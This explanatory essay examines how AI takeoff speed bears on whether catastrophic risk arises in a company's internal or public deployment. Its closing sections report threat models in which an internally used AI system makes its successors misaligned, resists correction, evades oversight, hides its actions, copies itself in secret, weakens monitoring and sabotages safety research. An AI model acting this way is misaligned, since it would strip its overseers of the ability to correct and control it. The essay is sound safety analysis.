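# Takeoff speed and whether AI risk concentrates in internal or external deployment

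## What takeoff speed, internal deployment and external deployment mean

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, use new systems for their own work before releasing them to the public. Internal deployment is when the company that built an AI system uses it for its own work, including AI research. External deployment is when anyone outside that company uses it. People who study catastrophic risk from AI disagree about which is more dangerous. Much of that disagreement may come from differing views on takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness in research to far beyond it.

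An AI company could have its newest model write most of its research code before anyone outside can use the model, and this is close to what happens now. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that AI generates about 90% of the company's internal code. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack skills, available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. The main danger could come from a model that helps build its successor inside the company, where only employees can watch it, or from the millions of copies that banks, hospitals and ministries might run a year later. Which is more dangerous depends a lot on how much AI improves during that year.

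### Takeoff speed, and what people confuse with it

Writers on AI have never agreed on one definition of takeoff. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* classifies takeoffs by how long they last. According to a summary by AI Impacts, a forecasting research group, a slow takeoff in his sense lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Many people who now say they believe in a fast takeoff expect it to last months, and their opponents often expect years, so both views would count as moderate by Bostrom's definition.

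Takeoff speed is distinct from timelines, the dates at which people expect powerful AI to arrive. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra illustrates the difference by supposing that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. People who agree on that date can still disagree about how many years of progress, at the old human pace, each later calendar year would bring. On the fast view, AI improves AI through software alone and becomes unfathomably superhuman within months, after which technologies that would have taken centuries arrive in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the same feedback loop must also run through the physical side of the AI industry, so the change takes years and outsiders see signs of it earlier. Sceptics expect research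 to go modestly faster, or only to keep up its old pace. Takeoff speed and timelines are still related, since Cotra notes that someone who expects a slower takeoff will probably also expect a later start.

A fast takeoff also doesn't require a sudden jump. Katja Grace of AI Impacts measures a jump by the number of years of earlier progress that would have produced the same improvement. Matthew Barnett's survey, *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, calls a takeoff continuous when AI develops roughly as past progress would have led one to expect. Continuous progress can still be very fast, as figures in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* show. Its author, Tom Davidson, modelled takeoff for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy using effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. His best guess was that going from AI that could do 20% of the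 economy's cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them takes 10,000 times more effective compute in training. He expected the amount used in the largest training runs to grow more than fivefold a year over that stretch, and possibly a hundredfold. Fivefold growth would close the gap in a little under six years, and hundredfold growth would close it in two. Davidson thinks the gap could be only tenfold, because human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains. In that case, hundredfold growth would close it in six months without a sudden jump.

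Concentration, meaning whether one project pulls away from the rest or many advance together, also varies separately from speed. In a long-running debate, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, expected a single system to outstrip the rest of the world's ability to control it, and the economist Robin Hanson disagreed. Hanson thought machine intelligence could make the economy double on a timescale of months, with the gains spread over many projects. He is often remembered as the advocate of slow progress, which Barnett points out is a misreading. A wiki table, *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, lists the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo as expecting no discontinuity but allowing that one project could get massively ahead.

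The best-known test of takeoff speed uses economic output. In *Takeoff speeds*, the alignment researcher Christiano (2018) called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. Otherwise, the takeoff is fast. Even a slow takeoff would involve growth of about 19% a year during the four-year doubling, whereas at roughly the familiar rate of 3% a year, doubling takes 23 years. Christiano also contrasted a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration shared by many actors, so his labels describe continuity and concentration as well as speed.

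Yudkowsky objected that the test leaves out his own view. He expects growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI system kills everyone within seconds, so output would never double in a year and the test would miss an extremely fast takeoff. The test could also mistake a slow takeoff for a fast one. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that AI may be too small a part of the economy to noticeably affect total growth until it is nearly transformative. Suppose AI accounts for 1% of output and grows tenfold every year while everything else stands still. Total output rises by 9% in the first year, 83% in the second and about 450% in the third, even though the AI sector's growth rate never changes.

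Both objections are to measuring takeoff by output, and Davidson's distinction between capabilities takeoff and impact takeoff resolves most of the problem. Capabilities takeoff is how fast AI's abilities improve, and impact takeoff is how fast its effects on some part of the world grow. If developers manage to align AI with human intentions, he expects AI to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to 100% in about three years, and the economy to make the corresponding use of those abilities in about ten. The economy would take longer because new technologies usually take decades to show up in growth figures, workers resist being replaced, and people will hesitate to hand over decisions. He expects use to stay close behind ability in AI research itself, because regulation matters less there and AI companies have the most to gain. A company might even prefer to use its best system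 to build a better one than to sell it.

The estimated chance of a fast takeoff depends heavily on which tasks are counted. Davidson put about 25% on a takeoff of less than a year when he counted tasks across the whole economy, and about 10% when he counted only tasks in AI research. Both figures assume the same future. They differ because AI research is likely to be automated earlier, so progress has already sped up by the time the economy-wide measurement starts. He called his probabilities not robust, and they are some years old, but better estimates would still depend on where the measurement starts. Ability in research is the measure to follow when assessing where risk lies, since a company can have it long before it shows in anyone's output.

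### Inside the company, outside it, and in between

In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues say that an AI system deployed internally may run with weaker safeguards than a public one. Public chatbots are trained to refuse harmful requests, but researchers inside the company also experiment with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with everything. The internal system may also have permissions that no customer's copy has: to read the company's code, merge its own code, use computing power for experiments, and in the extreme case alter its own weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) or the mechanisms that oversee its successors. Stix and colleagues present much of this as speculation, and they found no public evidence on which permissions companies actually grant.

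In this scheme, privileged access describes who may use the system, which could be the whole staff, a few teams or only the leadership. The smaller the group, the fewer people could notice abuse. Other AI systems can also be users, possibly the only ones. Privileged application describes the work the system does, which ranges from answering an employee's questions, to taking over part of a project, to acting as a virtual worker that replaces entire teams. Long internal use is not new, since OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it, but models can now do more of a company's research during such a period.

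Kwon and Casper, writing nine months later, keep these features and add three that concern oversight:

| Dimension | External deployment | Internal deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Refusal training, content filters, limits on use | Fewer safeguards; permission to run code and start training runs |
| Access | Metered and logged, through a fixed interface | Staff can rewrite the system's standing instructions and connect it to other AI systems |
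| Applications | Services for customers, with little sensitive data | AI research, business strategy, analysis of full user data |
| Visibility to regulators | User reports, outside researchers, press, competitors | Whatever the company discloses |
| System boundaries | A distinct product with stable versions | A shifting part of a network of systems |
| Accountability | Public criticism, which often leads to fixes | None from outside |

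The table is more definite than the evidence supports. On safeguards, Kwon and Casper describe as common practice what Stix and colleagues mostly present as a possibility, and the main concrete example in both works is helpful-only models. The entry on visibility is also slightly overstated, because Kwon and Casper themselves say that California's law SB 53 requires large developers to submit quarterly summaries of their internal use, although it sets up no independent check on them. Their more useful point may be that internal deployment is "upstream" of external deployment, since a company that uses its best systems to speed up research is determining which systems the public will get and when.

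A company can also make a limited release, giving access only to a few chosen partners, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. This counts as external deployment because people outside the company use the system, but it does little to narrow the internal-public gap, the difference in capability between the best system a company uses internally and the best one the public can use. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 post on the blog AI Futures Notes, dates the first internal use of Claude Mythos to 24 February and reports no public release in the four months that followed. The author guesses that limited release misses most of the benefits of a public one, because wide use reveals what a system can do and makes society at large aware of it.

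### What "most of the risk" can mean

Someone who claims that internal deployment "dominates" the risk could mean that the harm happens there, that the point of no return (the moment after which nobody can realistically prevent the catastrophe) occurs there, or that a safeguard would do the most good there. These can be different places, so people who seem to disagree about the location of risk are sometimes answering different questions.

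*Beware delaying public deployment* distinguishes the harm from the point of no return. In its example, a company uses an AI system internally, and the system autonomously does AI research and develops a more capable successor, which the company then releases to the public. If the successor has the goals and the ability to take over, it does so. The catastrophe happens in external deployment, but the internal system had already determined the successor's goals. The paper illustrates this with *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast in which a system called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds Agent-5, which is misaligned (it pursues goals its developers did not intend). By December of that year, company and government leaders defer to Agent-5, and one of its descendants kills humanity in 2030. The scenario is not evidence of how likely this is, but it shows that someone who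 looked only at the deaths would place the risk in external deployment in 2030, rather than in internal deployment in 2027.

The argument depends on whether people could still refuse the final release. The author grants that they could in theory, and that taking over from inside a company requires more capability than taking over after a public release. But the author argues that, in practice, a system that capable could appear safe in tests or outmanoeuvre the officials who decide, that competitive pressure would favour release, and that the system might escape or be stolen. If these worries are exaggerated, the point of no return moves to the release decision, and testing before release regains much of its value. One commenter made the opposite objection, guessing that takeover by a model still inside the company is much the greater risk, in which case even the harm would begin internally.

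Where a safeguard does the most good is a separate question. The post places the point of no return inside the company but recommends a change in external deployment. It advises against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use. A footnote goes further, saying that companies should release models that can nearly automate AI research *before* using them for that research. The reasoning is that outsiders can only understand and react to systems they can see. The main drawback, which the author acknowledges, is that rivals can use the same model for their own research, which speeds everyone up and shrinks the leader's margin.

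The distinctions hardly matter for some dangers. If a criminal uses a public model to help build a biological weapon, both the harm and the obvious safeguard, a model that refuses, are external. Gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI replaces them throughout the economy, culture and the state, would also happen externally, though perhaps without an identifiable point of no return.

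Some people think takeoff speed affects where AI risk concentrates. They argue that the faster AI improves once it does AI research, the more likely the point of no return is to come during internal deployment, before outsiders have used or even seen the systems involved. If takeoff is slow, they expect AI to spread through the economy while it is still improving, so the decisive events and the best chances to prevent a catastrophe would come mostly during external deployment.

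## When automated AI research speeds itself up

The case for a fast takeoff rests on a feedback loop that could run entirely inside an AI company. AI systems do part of the company's research, which produces better software, such as more efficient training methods or cleaner data. The same chips can then run more AI researchers or more capable ones, which improve the software again. New chips take years to design and manufacture, but a company can put a better model to work on its own research almost at once. For this reason, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on a software intelligence explosion, a sharp acceleration of AI progress driven by AI-made software improvements alone.

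Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, but AI systems might do much more of the work. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. AI systems use around 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person up to eight hours, roughly a working day, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. They allow for a tenfold error either way, but even two million is far more than the thousands the leading companies employ. The estimate assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would need no more computing power than today's systems, and that OpenAI would use all its capacity for research, leaving none for customers. Twenty million researchers would also duplicate a lot of each other's work.

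### The research equation

Studies of the loop mostly start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research drives growth. With A for the quality of the software and E for the amount of research effort, it is:

dA/dt = E^λ × A^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which software improves. The exponent λ (lambda) describes the effect of adding researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder new ideas become to find as the software gets better. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, meaning the proportion by which software improves in a given time:

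growth rate = E^λ / A^β

As A rises, the growth rate falls unless E rises too. To hold it steady, E^λ has to grow as fast as A^β, which happens when software doubles λ/β times for every doubling of research effort. This ratio is the returns to research effort, r. (When effort grows steadily, current effort and the cumulative total double equally often, so r also gives the doublings of software efficiency per doubling of cumulative research.)

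A human workforce grows only when the company hires. If AI does all the research, better software enlarges the workforce by itself. Chan and colleagues assume that software twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so that E equals A times some constant k. Putting kA in place of E gives:

growth rate = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

If r is below 1, λ is smaller than β and the exponent is negative, so software keeps improving, but its percentage growth rate falls with each improvement. If r is exactly 1, software improves at a constant percentage rate. If r is above 1, each doubling of the workforce produces more than one further doubling of efficiency, so each doubling takes less time than the last.

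The value of r determines whether the pace of research keeps rising, but not how fast it is at the start. Handing research to millions of AI workers could speed it up a great deal at the outset even if r is below 1. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year, with many of the same dangers.

### How fast the loop would run

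Suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.7, so that r is about 1.43, and suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), which is 2^0.3 or about 1.23, so the next doubling takes 81% as long. The second takes about 3.7 months and the third about 3.0. After 11 doublings, or a little under 22 months, software is improving about ten times as fast as at the start. If λ is 0.7 and β is 1 instead, r is 0.7 and each doubling takes 23% longer than the one before, so the tenth takes nearly two and a half years.

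Chan and colleagues do the same calculation with values estimated from the history of AI research. Averaged over three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how quickly software improvements cut the computing power needed for training. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as today, so what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

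Their r is slightly lower than in the first example, yet progress reaches the tenfold pace in 17 months instead of 22. The speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β, which is 0.39 in their case and 0.3 in the example, while r is only the ratio of the two. Their λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas Ord takes λ to be at most 1 because researchers duplicate work and have to coordinate. But both times are very short, so whether r exceeds 1 at all matters more than the difference between them.

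The evidence on that is thin. Chan and colleagues take their values from a 2025 article by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, whose central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide, and two of the three include values below 1. In Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a researcher at the organisation GovAI compares some of these figures with earlier estimates by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden and by Ege Erdil and colleagues, and adds a new one:

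| Field or measure | Estimate by | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| AI efficiency at fixed performance | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

The highest estimate is for language models, the most relevant field. However, AI companies were buying far more computing power during the years it covers, so some of the apparent software progress may come from having more chips, which Chan and colleagues think biases r upward. Other flaws bias r downward. Most estimates leave out improvements that companies make to a model after its main training run, and they treat a more capable AI as equivalent to several more researchers, although no number of mediocre researchers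 may be able to replace one genius. Ho and Whitfill measure research effort by counting people who publish papers, which could bias r either way. Economists have tested the equation only against growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates it has to describe here.

### What could slow the loop down

The equation already includes diminishing returns, as β. They are a real obstacle, since steady progress in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development has required more and more researchers. The calculation leaves out three other obstacles: limited computing power, tasks that AI can't do, and processes that take a long time however many researchers there are.

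Researchers test ideas by running experiments, which use a lot of computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs used only 10%. Suppose a test of a new training method is trustworthy only if it uses at least 1% of the computing power of the company's largest training run. If the company has enough chips to do ten runs of that size a year, it can instead do 1,000 tests. Better software reduces the computing power a given test needs, but it also makes the largest run more powerful, so the tests have to grow with it. The company can therefore still do only 1,000 tests a year, however many AI researchers it has.

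In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how far research labour can replace experiments, using changes in the relative prices of the two. On the limited data available, a software intelligence explosion looks impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Otherwise, labour might replace much of the computing power. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, and nobody has settled which assumption is right. Researchers already use very small models to predict how large ones will behave, and they may get better at it.

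A study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues gives more reason for doubt. They retrained old AI designs with and without particular innovations to see where past efficiency gains came from. Tadepalli reports that they accounted for a gain of about 6,900-fold between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on the size of the training run contributed a factor of about 2,700, and the rest contributed a factor of only 2.6. If this is right, much of what counts as software progress depended on companies having more chips each year, and a company with a fixed number of chips could not expect it to continue at the same rate.

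Training data could run short as well. The supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current pace after 2028. A shortage may hold back AI research less than fields like biology, because an AI agent can change some code, run it and quickly see whether the change helped.

Tasks that AI can't do are a separate problem. If research needs many kinds of work, the kinds left to people hold back the rest, even when AI labour on everything else is unlimited. Tadepalli works out how much. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, total research can exceed what people would manage alone by at most a factor of:

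(1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Here σ (sigma) measures how far extra work on one task can make up for too little work on another. At Tadepalli's main value of 0.61, automating half the tasks raises research output at most about sixfold, and automating 90% raises it at most about 370-fold. If extra work can't compensate at all, σ is 0 and the limits are twofold and tenfold. A few tasks that resist automation therefore don't stop the loop immediately, but their share has to keep shrinking for it to continue.

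This leads Tadepalli to split r into two numbers. The efficiency returns measure how quickly AI labour becomes more efficient at tasks it can already do, relative to the growth in research effort. The capability returns measure how quickly the limit set by tasks only humans can do rises. Progress keeps accelerating only if both exceed 1, because more efficient AI labour doesn't help with tasks AI can't do, and automating more tasks helps little if the same chips have to run all of them.

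To estimate the capability returns, Tadepalli uses the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A time horizon of one hour means that an AI system succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work still left to people. Tadepalli then removes the growth that came from more computing power and gets capability returns of 3.45. The efficiency returns are 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1. When Tadepalli draws the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both returns exceed 1 in 49% of draws, and only the efficiency returns fall short in another 37%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the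 data are too weak and the model leaves out the computing power used for experiments.

The capability figure is less reliable than its size suggests because it is based on the assumption that an AI system can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. Research tasks don't divide so neatly. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI systems generally outperform people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers finish in hours or days. If AI systems remain unable to do some fairly short tasks, those tasks could slow research even while the time horizon keeps growing.

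If AI is better at some research tasks than others, the result could also be a temporary burst of progress. Cunningham and colleagues consider training that depends on two processes, only one of which AI is good at improving. If the two use equal amounts of computing power and AI cuts one's use to almost nothing, the total still falls only by about half. Davidson and other economists have shown that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle overcome such bottlenecks, but nobody has good data on which tasks will be hard to automate.

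The last obstacle is training time, since a large run can take three months or more. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the ninth doubling lasts only about 16 days, so nearly six doublings of that length would fit inside a three-month run. A company can avoid some of the wait by improving an existing model without retraining it, or by making training more efficient, but there is no direct evidence on how much either would help.

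Ord shows that such delays rule out infinitely good software by a fixed date, which the research equation implies if taken literally with r above 1. With Chan and colleagues' values, that date would be about 19 months after the start, though Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes this would happen. If the time needed to go once around the loop, which he calls the generation time, can't fall below some minimum, only a limited number of rounds fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. Infinite growth would require the rounds to shrink towards zero quickly enough. An endless series of rounds lasting two years, one year, six months and so on would fit within four years, but Ord thinks it highly unlikely that companies could keep shortening them like this.

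Even with a minimum generation time, progress can accelerate if each round brings a larger proportional improvement than the last. Ord finds it plausible that growth would accelerate while machines replace people, settle at a fast but steady rate once the rounds can't get any shorter, and eventually level off. This could easily be a fast takeoff in the sense used here, since the steady rate might be many times today's.

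### Whether today's loop is strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress has already reached self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that it would speed up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips. In their model it has if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

returns to research × research gained from better AI × AI capability gained from better software

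They set the returns to research at 1 because the efficiency of AI software and the main research inputs both appear to have roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. On that scale, the last quantity is about 6.5, so the middle one must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means one more point on the index must make AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by 15%.

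The actual productivity gain seems to be lower than 15% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive, and one influential trial from that year found that it made them less productive. In 2026, Anthropic staff estimated that using Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, while 15% per point would have required roughly a tenfold gain.

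Even 9% is probably too high. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, which would be only 2% to 4% per point over the same range. Anthropic engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but lines of code are a loose measure of research. Labour is also only one input to research, so making staff twice as productive doesn't double what the company discovers.

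However, an average since early 2025 is weak evidence about the newest systems. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 models. Forecasters were more cautious in August 2025, when METR asked them how likely it was that growth in effective compute would accelerate threefold by 2029. The median expert gave it a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of accurate predictions, gave it 8%.

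The 15% threshold is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that the efficiency of AI software improves threefold a year, but they also cite one estimate of tenfold. With the tenfold figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. The threshold would rise if research inputs are growing faster than they assumed. This is also possible, because OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, and even weaker evidence about 2027.

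Crossing the threshold might not improve every ability equally. AI could quickly get better at work whose results are easy to check, such as making code run faster, while improving slowly at judging which research is worth doing. Cunningham and colleagues think this kind of narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, though a narrow system might discover a method that makes AI better at everything.

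### What researchers would need to measure

The most useful number may be how quickly AI gets cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress takes off, more than all the other inputs together. None of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress led to an intelligence explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. But the estimates Tadepalli uses range from about 9% a year to more than threefold a year, and the most direct one comes from the prices of a small set of openly available models. AI companies could measure the rate in their own best systems.

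Companies could also test whether computing power is a bottleneck. Ideally they would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare the results, but this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or twice both. If doubling the researchers alone would help almost as much as doubling both, adding many AI researchers could speed up progress on the chips a company already has. If it would hardly help, the feedback loop would soon stall without more chips.

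Estimating the returns to research requires knowing how companies divide their spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. No public figure exists for spending on running AI researchers. To measure how much each gain in capability adds to research output, companies could give randomly chosen researchers a more capable model and compare their output with that of colleagues using an older one. This would be much better evidence than asking people how productive they feel. Ord would also measure the generation time, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it, because it limits how far the loop can accelerate.

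Even with better data, the estimates could be wrong. Ord shows that measurements over a limited period can't prove that progress will keep accelerating or that it won't, because the returns may change later. The estimates are also so close to the threshold that a small error could change the conclusion. For now, outsiders can't make most of these measurements because only the companies have the information. Chan and colleagues want governments to require standardised reports on it.

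## Why a fast software takeoff puts the decisive events inside one company

A company can run the software feedback loop with the chips, staff and models it already has. Releasing a model takes longer, because the company has to test it, build safeguards against misuse and sometimes get a government's agreement. Meanwhile its researchers use the model to build better ones. Outsiders therefore see AI as it was some months ago, and the faster AI improves, the further what they see lags behind the company's newest models. If takeoff is fast, the point of no return could come during those months.

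Companies have strong reasons to use their best systems internally first. AI researchers are their scarcest and most valuable staff, and Stix and colleagues think that a company able to multiply its researchers with AI might soon care little about the revenue from selling access. Kwon and Casper report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has set the goal of "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Competition now pushes companies to release models quickly, but it could later push them to withhold models, since rivals can't learn from a system they have no access to. The company Safe Superintelligence says that its only product will be a safe superintelligence, so anything it builds before then would probably stay internal.

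Researchers disagree about whether companies will release models capable of AI research. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected companies to keep such models internal, and 20% expected public release. Participants also named pressures towards release, including the need for income, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting about new capabilities. The sample is small, and a company could also sell a weaker version while keeping the full one internal.

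### The arithmetic of the gap

The internal-public gap depends on how much progress a company makes between first using a system and releasing it. If progress runs at a steady multiple of today's pace, then:

gap = release delay × pace

The table gives the gap in months of progress at today's pace. A four-month delay is a gap of four months now, but it would be a gap of 40 months if progress were ten times faster. The table also converts the gap into software efficiency, using the 4.5-month doubling time from which Chan and colleagues start their calculation.

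| Pace of progress, relative to today | Gap after a four-month delay, in months of today's progress | Efficiency of the company's software, relative to the public's | Delay that would keep the gap at four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.9 times | 4 months |
| 2 | 8 | 3.4 times | 2 months |
| 5 | 20 | 22 times | 24 days |
| 10 | 40 | 470 times | 12 days |

A company working at ten times today's pace would have to release each system within 12 days of first using it to keep the gap between its internal and public systems from growing. AI could speed up some testing, but outside testers and officials work at human speed, and more dangerous systems may need longer checks.

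Some researchers take a tenfold pace seriously as a possibility, though not as a forecast. In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Davidson called it a real possibility once AI can do all the cognitive work of a company's researchers. He calculated that a year at that pace would make training about 10,000 times more efficient, which he compared to going from GPT-2 to almost GPT-4, models that OpenAI released four years apart. Stix and colleagues consider a milder case in which AI raises the yearly gain in software efficiency from threefold to ninefold. A ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains, so the company would make two years of progress in one, although Stix and colleagues call this a tripling of the rate. A four-month delay would then equal eight months of progress at the earlier pace.

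All of this can happen without companies holding models back for longer than they used to. OpenAI kept o1, an early reasoning model, secret for ten months, according to *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The post suggests that competition now makes companies release models fairly soon after training and testing them. But if companies halved their delays while progress became ten times as fast, the gap between their internal and public models would still be five times as large.

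### Claude Mythos and the open-weight lag

In a recent case, Anthropic staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview widely on 24 February, after a 24-hour alignment review, according to the company's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a limited release through Project Glasswing on 7 April but never made it public. Instead, on 9 June, it released Fable 5, a different model of the same class with stronger safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a model like this.

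The public therefore got a comparable model 105 days after Anthropic's staff did, but only briefly. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Access returned on 1 July, 127 days after the first internal use of Mythos Preview. *Beware delaying public deployment*, which dates from the suspension, is correct that Mythos Preview had gone four months without a public release, but it omits the three days when anyone could use a comparable model.

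Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview did not speed up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one, though it was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model. If that judgment is right, Anthropic made less than seven months of progress, at the old pace, in the 105 days. At ten times that pace, it would have made nearly three years of progress. The 105 days are also only the time the public took to reach Anthropic's February level, and Anthropic's staff may have been using something better by June.

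The release also left the gap open in some areas. Fable 5 passes questions about cybersecurity and most questions about biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. *Beware delaying public deployment* adds that Anthropic has begun trying to block the use of its models for frontier AI research. If that works, outsiders who have the model still won't be able to use it for the research that drives the feedback loop.

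People without access to a leading company's systems can still use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, these have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An October 2025 estimate was about three months. The lag is longer in cybersecurity, at six to seven months by Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a cybersecurity lag of four to seven months for a model released in June, down from six to ten months for earlier models. These figures don't show a clear trend.

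The estimates compare models that outsiders can test, so any time a model spends in internal use may add to the lag. Adding Mythos's 105 days of internal use to the four-month lag puts someone with a downloaded model seven to eight months behind a leading company's staff. If everyone worked ten times faster and the delays stayed the same, that gap would equal more than six years of progress at today's pace.

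But the delays might change. Some developers catch up by distillation, training a model on the answers of a better one, and they can't do this with a model that nobody outside the company can use. The leader might also be the only one to speed up. Suppose it is four months ahead and then works ten times faster for six months, while everyone else continues at the old pace. It makes 60 months of progress and they make six, so its lead grows to 58 months.

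### How the research system settles its successor's goals

A large gap matters most if something irreversible can happen before outsiders catch up. *Beware delaying public deployment* describes two steps. In the first, an AI system inside the company builds a successor and determines its goals. In the second, the company releases the successor, and it takes over. The paper places the irreversible event in the first step. If the successor doesn't take over, the company also uses it for research, and the two steps repeat.

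An AI system that does most of a company's research can influence its successor by writing the training code, preparing the data and helping design the tests. Davidson worries that even a slightly misaligned system could use this position to deliberately make later generations misaligned. He also suspects that misaligned systems hold on to their goals more firmly than aligned ones, presumably because a misaligned system has a reason to prevent people from correcting it.

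Takeoff speed determines how many new generations of models a company can build between finishing a model and releasing it. Suppose each generation takes a year of progress at today's pace, and a company needs four months to release a model. It would not finish a successor in that time today, but at ten times the pace it would finish three. By the time the public first used the original model, the third successor could be running the company's research, and anything outsiders learned from the released model would be three generations out of date.

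The fictional forecast *AI 2027* follows this pattern. The public has only models that are months behind, so only the company and a few senior officials see the acceleration. *Beware delaying public deployment* gives this secrecy as one reason nobody in the story acts effectively. A law or public protest in 2028 would come too late, because Agent-4 builds the misaligned Agent-5 in 2027.

Stix and colleagues describe in more detail how the first misaligned system might arise. In their scenario, a company tells an AI system to improve AI research. The system cuts the cost of training to a third, so the company gives it more computing power and more freedom. It then runs into ethics reviews, legal questions and people who want to change its goal, all of which slow the research. Each time it gets around one of these obstacles, training rewards the result. Over time it learns to seek power, avoid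 oversight and hide what it is doing. From inside the company, it could make secret copies of itself, weaken the monitoring or sabotage safety research that might expose it.

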